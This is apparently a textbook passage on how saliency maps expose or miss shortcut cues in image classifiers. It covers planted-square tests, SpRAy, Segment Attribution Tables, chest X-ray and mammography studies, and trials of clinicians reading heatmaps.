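Testing at a new hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. Networks can recognise the patient's sex and position and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If these are correlated with COVID-19 in both, a network that uses them will also appear accurate at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that real signs of disease account for less than half of their networks' performance.

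### A cue planted in one corner

When researchers plant a cue themselves, they know where a map should be brightest. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a small test of this kind. (According to its preface, an AI model wrote most of the book.) Two networks learned to distinguish cats from cars in 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with 300 training images per class. One trained on the ordinary photographs, and the other trained on copies in which every car picture had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top-left corner.

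The last two columns of the table give the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel fell inside that square, or where the square would have been. A randomly chosen pixel would fall there about 2% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary images | marked images | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| marked cars | marked images | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
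| marked cars | unmarked images | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

Both methods found the shortcut almost every time on marked images, and neither wrongly reported one in the ordinary network. Comparing accuracy on marked and unmarked images also reveals the shortcut, without any map. Assuming that half of the test images show cars and only the cars carry the square, removing the square made the second network miss 70 more cars in every 100. The ordinary network scored 86.5% on unmarked images, slightly better than on marked ones.

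The results on unmarked images are harder to interpret. As with the pattern blocks in BlockMNIST, the gradient may be accurate on these images, since painting a white square in the corner would change the score. But a reader who didn't know about the square would see the map highlight an ordinary patch of road or sky and might dismiss it as noise.

Grad-CAM's 92% may come at least partly from how the map's maximum is found, though Birchfield takes it as a sign that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy method when the cue is absent. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, so if nothing in an unmarked picture supports "car", the whole map can be zero. Programs that search such a map for its maximum commonly return the first pixel, which is in the top-left corner. Putting the square in a different corner would show how much of the 92% arose this way.

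A white square in a fixed corner is also an easy cue to find, because the person checking the maps knows where to look. To find an unknown shortcut, someone has to notice the highlighted area, work out what it shows and suspect that it shouldn't matter. Maps can also miss a cue that the network uses. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, warn that the explanation of a particular image may not show a shortcut even when the model consistently exploits it.

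### A location is not a reason

A saliency map marks regions of an image, and one region can contain several cues. The wolf classifier's maps marked the snow, but the classifier may have been responding to any light background. Its inputs came from an early layer of a network, where features respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and *Why Should I Trust You?* describes the cue as snow or a light background. The map would mark the same superpixels in either case. Replacing the snow with pale sand would help to separate the two explanations, because if the classifier still predicted "wolf", a light background would be enough.

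The same uncertainty affects maps that mark the right object. In PASCAL VOC's sheep pictures, the SVM's map highlighted the wool, while the network's map highlighted the animal's outline. Bach and colleagues conclude that the SVM used the wool's texture and the network used the sheep's shape. They attribute most of the gap in average precision (74.0% for the network, 49.6% for the SVM) to the network's ability to recognise the shape.

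The classifiers' design supports part of this conclusion. The SVM computes its features from a greyscale copy of the photograph, so it can't have used colour. The network receives a smaller image in which the texture of wool is harder to see. But heat along an outline could also mean that the network responds to the contrast between wool and grass, regardless of the border's shape. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation also tend to reproduce outlines whatever the last layers have learned. A more direct test would keep the outline and fill it with another texture, then keep the wool and scramble the outline.

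Maps for two classes can also mark the same region. Suppose a dog's face adds 4 to the score for "husky" and 5 to the score for "wolf", and the rest of the picture adds nothing to either, so the classifier predicts "wolf". If the program rescales each map to its own maximum, both show a bright face and a dark background. A person who sees only the "wolf" map may find it convincing, even though the "husky" map looks identical.

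Subtracting one map from the other before rescaling would show that the face favours "wolf" by 1, but not whether this was due to eye colour, muzzle length or fur texture.

### Patterns across many maps

Thousands of maps are too many to study one by one, and a shortcut may appear in only a few of them. The simplest summary is an average map for each class. Averaging exposed the copyright tag because the tag always appeared in about the same place, but it would blur a cue whose position varies from image to image.

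Bach and colleagues also calculated a ratio for each class: the average positive attribution per pixel outside the object's bounding box, divided by the average inside it. A ratio of 2 means background pixels received twice as much positive attribution, on average, as pixels in the box. The SVM's ratios were particularly high for boats and aeroplanes. The measure is approximate because a rectangular box around a slanted aeroplane contains a lot of sky. It also can't detect a shortcut inside the box.

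Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts the maps into groups:

1. Compute a map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and divide the resulting web of links into clusters.
4. Choose the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated clusters.
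5. Have a person inspect the clusters and decide what each one has in common.

SpRAy found four clusters among the SVM's maps for horse pictures. The maps in one cluster marked a horse and rider, and those in another marked hurdles and other signs of a riding event. The other two clusters marked the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the convolutional network, which did not rely on the tag. The network needs square images, so the program filled the strips beside or above each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes this usually produced smooth blue strips, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the strips were filled strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this shortcut.

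Hinns and Martens object that clustering maps sorts them mainly by position, not by what lies at that position. The two clusters for the same tag bear them out. Their alternative, Segment Attribution Tables, uses a segmentation model, a program that outlines the parts of an image and names them. For each named part, the table gives the mean attribution:

mean attribution = sum of the attributions in the part / number of pixels in the part.

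The parts of each image are then ranked by the size of this mean, so that maps with different scales can be compared. In a test with watermarks planted on animal pictures, the segmentation model found the watermark in 247 of 250 images. The watermark's average rank was 1.92, while the next part, the mane, averaged 5.55. Hinns and Martens report that the tables also revealed shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of images and hardly affected accuracy.

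The average ranks depend heavily on how missing parts are counted. The segmentation model found teeth in 26 of 100 chihuahua pictures. In a standard network's maps, the teeth had an average rank of 2.65 across those 26, ahead of the nose at 2.92. When Hinns and Martens counted a missing part as ranking last, the teeth fell to 7.78 and the nose only to 3.18. A copyright tag in a fifth of the pictures would fall too, so they also show the average for only the images that contain the part. They found that six saliency methods largely agreed on the chihuahuas, but warn that this partly reflects which parts the segmentation model detects most often.

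The tables can also miss a shortcut that nobody has named. For the chihuahuas, the researchers asked a chatbot for twelve characteristic parts and edited its list. A list of eyes, ears and paws leaves out cues such as a tag or a blue strip. The segmentation model can select the parts instead, but the tables will still miss any cue it can't outline.

### Testing the suspicion

Counterfactual Frequency Tables, an earlier method by Hinns and Martens, alters named parts of many images and counts how often each alteration changes the label. This measures each part's effect directly, but it takes many runs of the classifier and finds no label-changing edit for some images. Hinns and Martens also note that simple blurring often works poorly with large modern networks, so the edit needs to be chosen with care.

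A few hundred edited images can be enough to test a single suspected cue. To test the copyright tag, a researcher could remove it from many horse pictures and paste it into many car pictures. In a second copy of each picture, the researcher would edit a patch of the same size elsewhere, to separate the effect of the tag from the effect of editing. The researcher would then count how many labels change under each kind of edit. If pasting the tag into 100 randomly chosen car pictures changes no labels, the true rate of label changes for such pictures is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would leave all 100 unchanged only about 5% of the time. It also helps to record the model's scores, since the tag may shift them without changing the label.

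Such a test measures the classifier's response directly, so it avoids the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for complete and linear maps. The test shows that a classifier uses a cue, but not that the cue is a shortcut. The cue could be a suppressor, like the blank wall under the flickering lamp. To rule that out, the researcher also has to check that the cue predicts the label by itself in the training data, as the copyright tag does.

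The saliency maps in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The paper describes the wires, tubes and annotations as "possibly" shortcuts, and the maps alone are not enough to support a stronger claim. Painting over the wires in many X-rays, and comparing the effect with painting over patches of the same size elsewhere, would show whether the network's prediction depends on them.

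## Saliency maps in hospitals and in studies with human readers

A researcher who suspects a shortcut can edit hundreds of X-rays and count how many predicted labels change, but a doctor has only one patient, one prediction and perhaps a heatmap. Chapagai and colleagues describe the usual assumption that the reader of a heatmap will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. For heatmaps to help in this way, those for wrong predictions have to look different from those for correct ones, and doctors have to act on the difference. Researchers can test the first condition with labelled X-rays, but they need experiments with doctors to test the second.

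### Maps beside radiologists' outlines

CheXlocalize, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, can be used to compare saliency maps with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, on the test images. Three other radiologists marked the same findings independently. Their marks did not match the first outlines perfectly, and the maps are judged against their level of agreement.

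The comparison measures overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate, taken from a test called the pointing game, is how often a map's brightest pixel falls inside the reference outline. For radiologists, the test uses the point they consider most representative of the finding.

The seven methods in the comparison were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM's overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower, averaged over the ten findings.

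The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower. The maps generally did worse on small findings and on long or irregular ones. They also did badly on tubes, pacemakers and other devices, although the network recognised these very well. It scored an X-ray with a device higher than one without about 97% of the time, but the brightest pixel of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

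One possible cause is Grad-CAM's coarse grid. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each of the grid's 14 columns covers about 143 pixels. Another possible cause is that the network used something else in the image, as in the brain-scan study.

The human standard is uncertain for some findings. The radiologists' average overlap with the reference was highest for enlarged hearts, at 0.72. Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly better than theirs for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), but its hit rate was not significantly better for any finding.

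Overlap also tended to be higher when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29 across all findings. But a doctor can read the confidence directly, so a map is useful as a warning only if it adds information that the confidence doesn't provide.

### A warning score for a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps add any information beyond a network's confidence. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then ran both on 21,834 X-rays of other patients from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about one finding on one X-ray.

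A network flags a finding when its margin is positive, meaning its score is above a threshold the researchers had set using NIH images. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital, so a signal that picked out the wrong flags without anyone having to check them would be valuable.

The researchers first measured how well the maps located disease. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. The radiologists' hit rate was 88.8%. Hit rates varied widely between findings. For the convolutional network, the rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

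Nobody outlines the disease on a new patient's X-ray in advance, so a warning signal can't depend on such outlines. Chapagai and colleagues used what they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's heat inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers).

A separate program finds the lungs and heart, and the chest region is a slightly enlarged outline around them. Enrichment is the share of the map's heat inside this region divided by the share of the image the region covers, so a map that is equally bright everywhere has an enrichment of 1. If the region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which is typical of the images the convolutional network flags. Dividing by the region's size accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

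Enrichment can reveal that a network relies on a letter in the corner of the X-ray. It is much less sensitive to mistakes within the chest, because heat on healthy lung tissue counts as much as heat on a tumour.

### What enrichment added to confidence

Chapagai and colleagues judged each warning signal by how often a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher on it than a randomly chosen wrong flag. This measure is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. They tested the margin and enrichment separately. They also built a confidence detector from the margin and the agreement between the network's predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image, and checked whether adding enrichment improved it. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, so fitting it used no labels from the other hospitals.

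| Network | Hospital | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Confidence detector | Detector with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Convolutional | Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Convolutional | Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
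| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

At the training hospital, enrichment barely separated right flags from wrong ones. It improved the detector by at most 0.0048 at any hospital, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011. Confidence was a modest signal, but more useful than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

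The maps depended on what the networks had learned. When the researchers randomised the layer that computes the class scores, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero for both networks. The maps passed this randomisation test but still weren't useful as warnings.

Chapagai and colleagues think this is because a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, which lies in the chest just as it does for a correct flag. In the convolutional network, the map only spreads the class score over the image. The transformer's map has no such link to the score, yet the result was also negative. Grad-CAM worked poorly on the transformer, producing nearly uniform maps, so the researchers also tried LIME and SHAP on a sample of its flags. Neither helped identify the errors.

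### A relation that reversed between hospitals

The exception in the table is the convolutional network in Hanoi, where enrichment alone scored 0.618 but adding it made the detector worse. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right, so the detector adjusted its scores in the wrong direction.

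A change in the mix of diseases can produce such a reversal even if the maps contain no information about individual errors. At the NIH, the convolutional network's flags had a median enrichment of 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. Suppose every flag has the median value for its finding, and two hospitals each have 100 flags of each kind. At hospital A, 30 of the heart flags and 50 of the infiltration flags are correct. At hospital B, 50 of the heart flags and 30 of the infiltration flags are correct. Enrichment then scores 0.40 at A and 0.60 at B, even though correct and incorrect flags for the same finding have the same enrichment.

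Results on real data are consistent with this. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at one hospital at a time, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 comparisons for the convolutional network and in none of 23 for the transformer. The margin beat chance in 14 and 18 of the same comparisons. They attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings and errors but are less certain about the rest. Five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, but the NIH labels come from written reports and contain mistakes, so some flags counted as wrong in the NIH data are probably real findings.

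To address this problem, the researchers refitted the detector separately at each hospital using local labels. In Hanoi, enrichment then counted in favour of a flag, but the improvement was only 0.009 and could have been due to chance. The results were better for missed findings, which are diseases that a network fails to flag. Refitting with enrichment improved their detection by 0.030 at Stanford for the convolutional network and by 0.052 for the transformer. In the convolutional network, missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives, presumably because the network had found evidence of the disease but not quite enough to flag it.

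This is the most favourable result for maps in the study, although the refitting was not part of the original plan. Refitting also requires labelled images from the new hospital, which Chapagai and colleagues think would be better used to reset the thresholds. At Stanford, the convolutional network found only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. It still ranked these X-rays well, but its threshold was too high for the new hospital.

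The negative result applies to one measure of a saliency map, its concentration on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that other measures, such as disagreement between saliency methods, might behave differently. They did not test attribution methods designed for transformers. A radiologist who looks at a map can also compare the marked patch with the tissue beneath it, and enrichment does not include that comparison.

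### Mammograms of dense breasts

Saliency maps might also work better for some patients than for others. Dense breast tissue and many tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a tumour. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) asked whether the maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts. If they do, the patients whose images are hardest to read get the least reliable maps.

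Jaheen used 1,345 mammograms with cancer from 751 patients and trained three types of convolutional network to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. None of the networks had seen the patients whose images they were tested on. A map scored a hit if its peak fell within 5 millimetres of the cancer. The other measure, energy lift, compares the brightness of the map inside and outside the lesion:

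lift = log₂ (heat per pixel in the lesion / heat per pixel in the rest of the breast).

A uniform map has a lift of 0 whatever the size of the lesion, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and receives 10% of the heat, the ratio is (0.10/0.02)/(0.90/0.98) = 5.4, or 2.4 bits. (Jaheen mixes in 1% of a uniform map so that the lift stays finite when a lesion receives no heat.)

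All three saliency methods did worse in dense breasts. Grad-CAM's peak fell on 44% of cancers there, compared with 58% in other breasts. The table shows the gaps, and negative numbers mean the maps were worse in dense breasts.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Lift, before adjustment | Lift, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
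| Occlusion | −12.7 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

The adjustment accounts for differences between the two groups of cases, such as lesion size and type. Type mattered most. In dense breasts, 58.7% of the cancers were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8% in other breasts. Lift was 1.81 bits lower for calcifications than for solid lumps, so this difference alone would produce a gap of about 0.27 × 1.81 = 0.49 bits.

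The adjusted gap may not be the fairer one. If dense tissue hides solid lumps, radiologists will find fewer of them there, and calcifications will make up a larger share of the known cancers. Lesion type is then partly a consequence of density, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect being studied. The adjustment also doesn't change the map a patient gets. When Jaheen adjusted only for breast size, the angle of the view and an indicator of which scanner was used, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits.

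Occlusion's remaining gap of −0.56 bits was statistically significant in the main test, but it came mostly from one network, EfficientNet. The gap shrank to −0.24 bits when Jaheen let the effects of lesion type and the other factors differ between saliency methods, and none of the gaps was significant in that analysis. The analysis was exploratory, but a statistical check favoured its model over the main one, so there is little evidence that occlusion is especially weak.

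### Whether the image, the network or the map is responsible

Jaheen used several controls to look for the source of the gaps. One was a map made without any classifier, which marks small spots brighter than their surroundings. Its lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so cancers there stand out less in the image itself. All three saliency methods had larger unadjusted gaps than this, but only occlusion's was significantly larger after correction for the number of tests.

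Another control replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones. The density gap then disappeared for Grad-CAM, and for Integrated Gradients on the one network where Jaheen tried it. The gap therefore depends on what the networks learned, not just on the image.

The most informative control measured how much the networks relied on the cancer. Jaheen filled in the lesion with tissue like that around it, recorded how far the malignancy score fell, and subtracted the average fall after filling in patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This net fall was smaller in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. The networks apparently used the cancer less there, so a map that highlights it less may be partly right. A removal test based on ROAD is consistent with this, as it found no significant difference in the maps' faithfulness after adjustment. The networks were also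 less accurate in dense breasts, so their weaker reliance on the cancer is a practical concern.

Jaheen acknowledges that the study draws on a narrow set of images, all scans of old film from a single collection. A radiologist had found every lesion in the collection, so it lacks cancers that dense tissue hides completely, which are the cases where a screening programme would most need help.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

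Neither of these studies asked anyone to read the maps, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did. It was a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

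The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then received predictions for six more patients, three from an ordinary model and three from a model with a systematic bias. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were heatmaps laid over the X-rays. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

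| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heatmaps marked signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour says in the article that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

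With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or lowered it slightly further, so the study doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless against bias. But clinicians who saw the heatmaps were still 9.1 points below their unaided accuracy (interval 4.9 to 13.2), so a hospital can't count on heatmaps to cancel the harm. With the ordinary model, the intervals for clinicians with and without heatmaps overlap widely, so the evidence that the heatmaps themselves helped is weak.

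Different tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the wolf and husky experiment, in which maps led most students to suspect the snow. The students had to say how a classifier worked, while the clinicians had to diagnose patients and each saw only three biased predictions. Someone treating a patient may miss, or explain away, a pattern that is obvious to someone auditing a model.

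### Marked regions and quick agreement

A marked region can help physicians when an AI tool's advice is correct. In a 2022 study, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool, which was wrong for two of them. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw a box around the region that supposedly supported the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's.

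When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical X-rays. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also spent less time on the advice, an average of about 19 seconds instead of 23. But they moved towards the tool's answer faster whether it was right or wrong, so the boxes may have encouraged them to accept the answer without checking it.

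The benefit also depended on the reader and on the tool's stated confidence. Boxes helped the radiologists when correct advice came with low confidence, and helped physicians from other specialties when the stated confidence was high.

No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the boxes added to the effect of the advice. Radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand, and the boxes were much neater than a typical heatmap. The CheXlocalize results suggest that a real saliency method would often mark a less accurate location. The experiment shows how physicians respond to a marked region, but an actual saliency map could have a smaller effect.

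### Adding a map to a prediction

One experiment separated the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its saliency map. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The second increase, about seven more correct answers in 875 readings, was not statistically significant.

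The order of the conditions makes both steps harder to interpret. As in the wolf and husky experiment, some of the gain may come from readers taking a second look. By the time they saw the map, readers had already used the prediction to correct many of their easily corrected mistakes, so the map had less room to help. Comparing separate groups, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, avoids both problems.

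Clinicians often like the maps. The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians from several specialties rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and ease of understanding. These ratings measure plausibility, and high trust is good only when the prediction is correct. The physicians who quickly agreed with boxed advice also trusted it when it was wrong.

Readers may also prefer a different kind of explanation. In another experiment in the review, 118 people were randomly assigned to see explanations from LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or counterfactual images, which are versions of an image altered to change the model's prediction. The counterfactual images scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Unlike a heatmap, an altered image can show what would have to change in a region as well as where the region is. But the participants were not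 medical experts, and it is not yet known whether clinicians would have the same preference or catch more of a model's errors.
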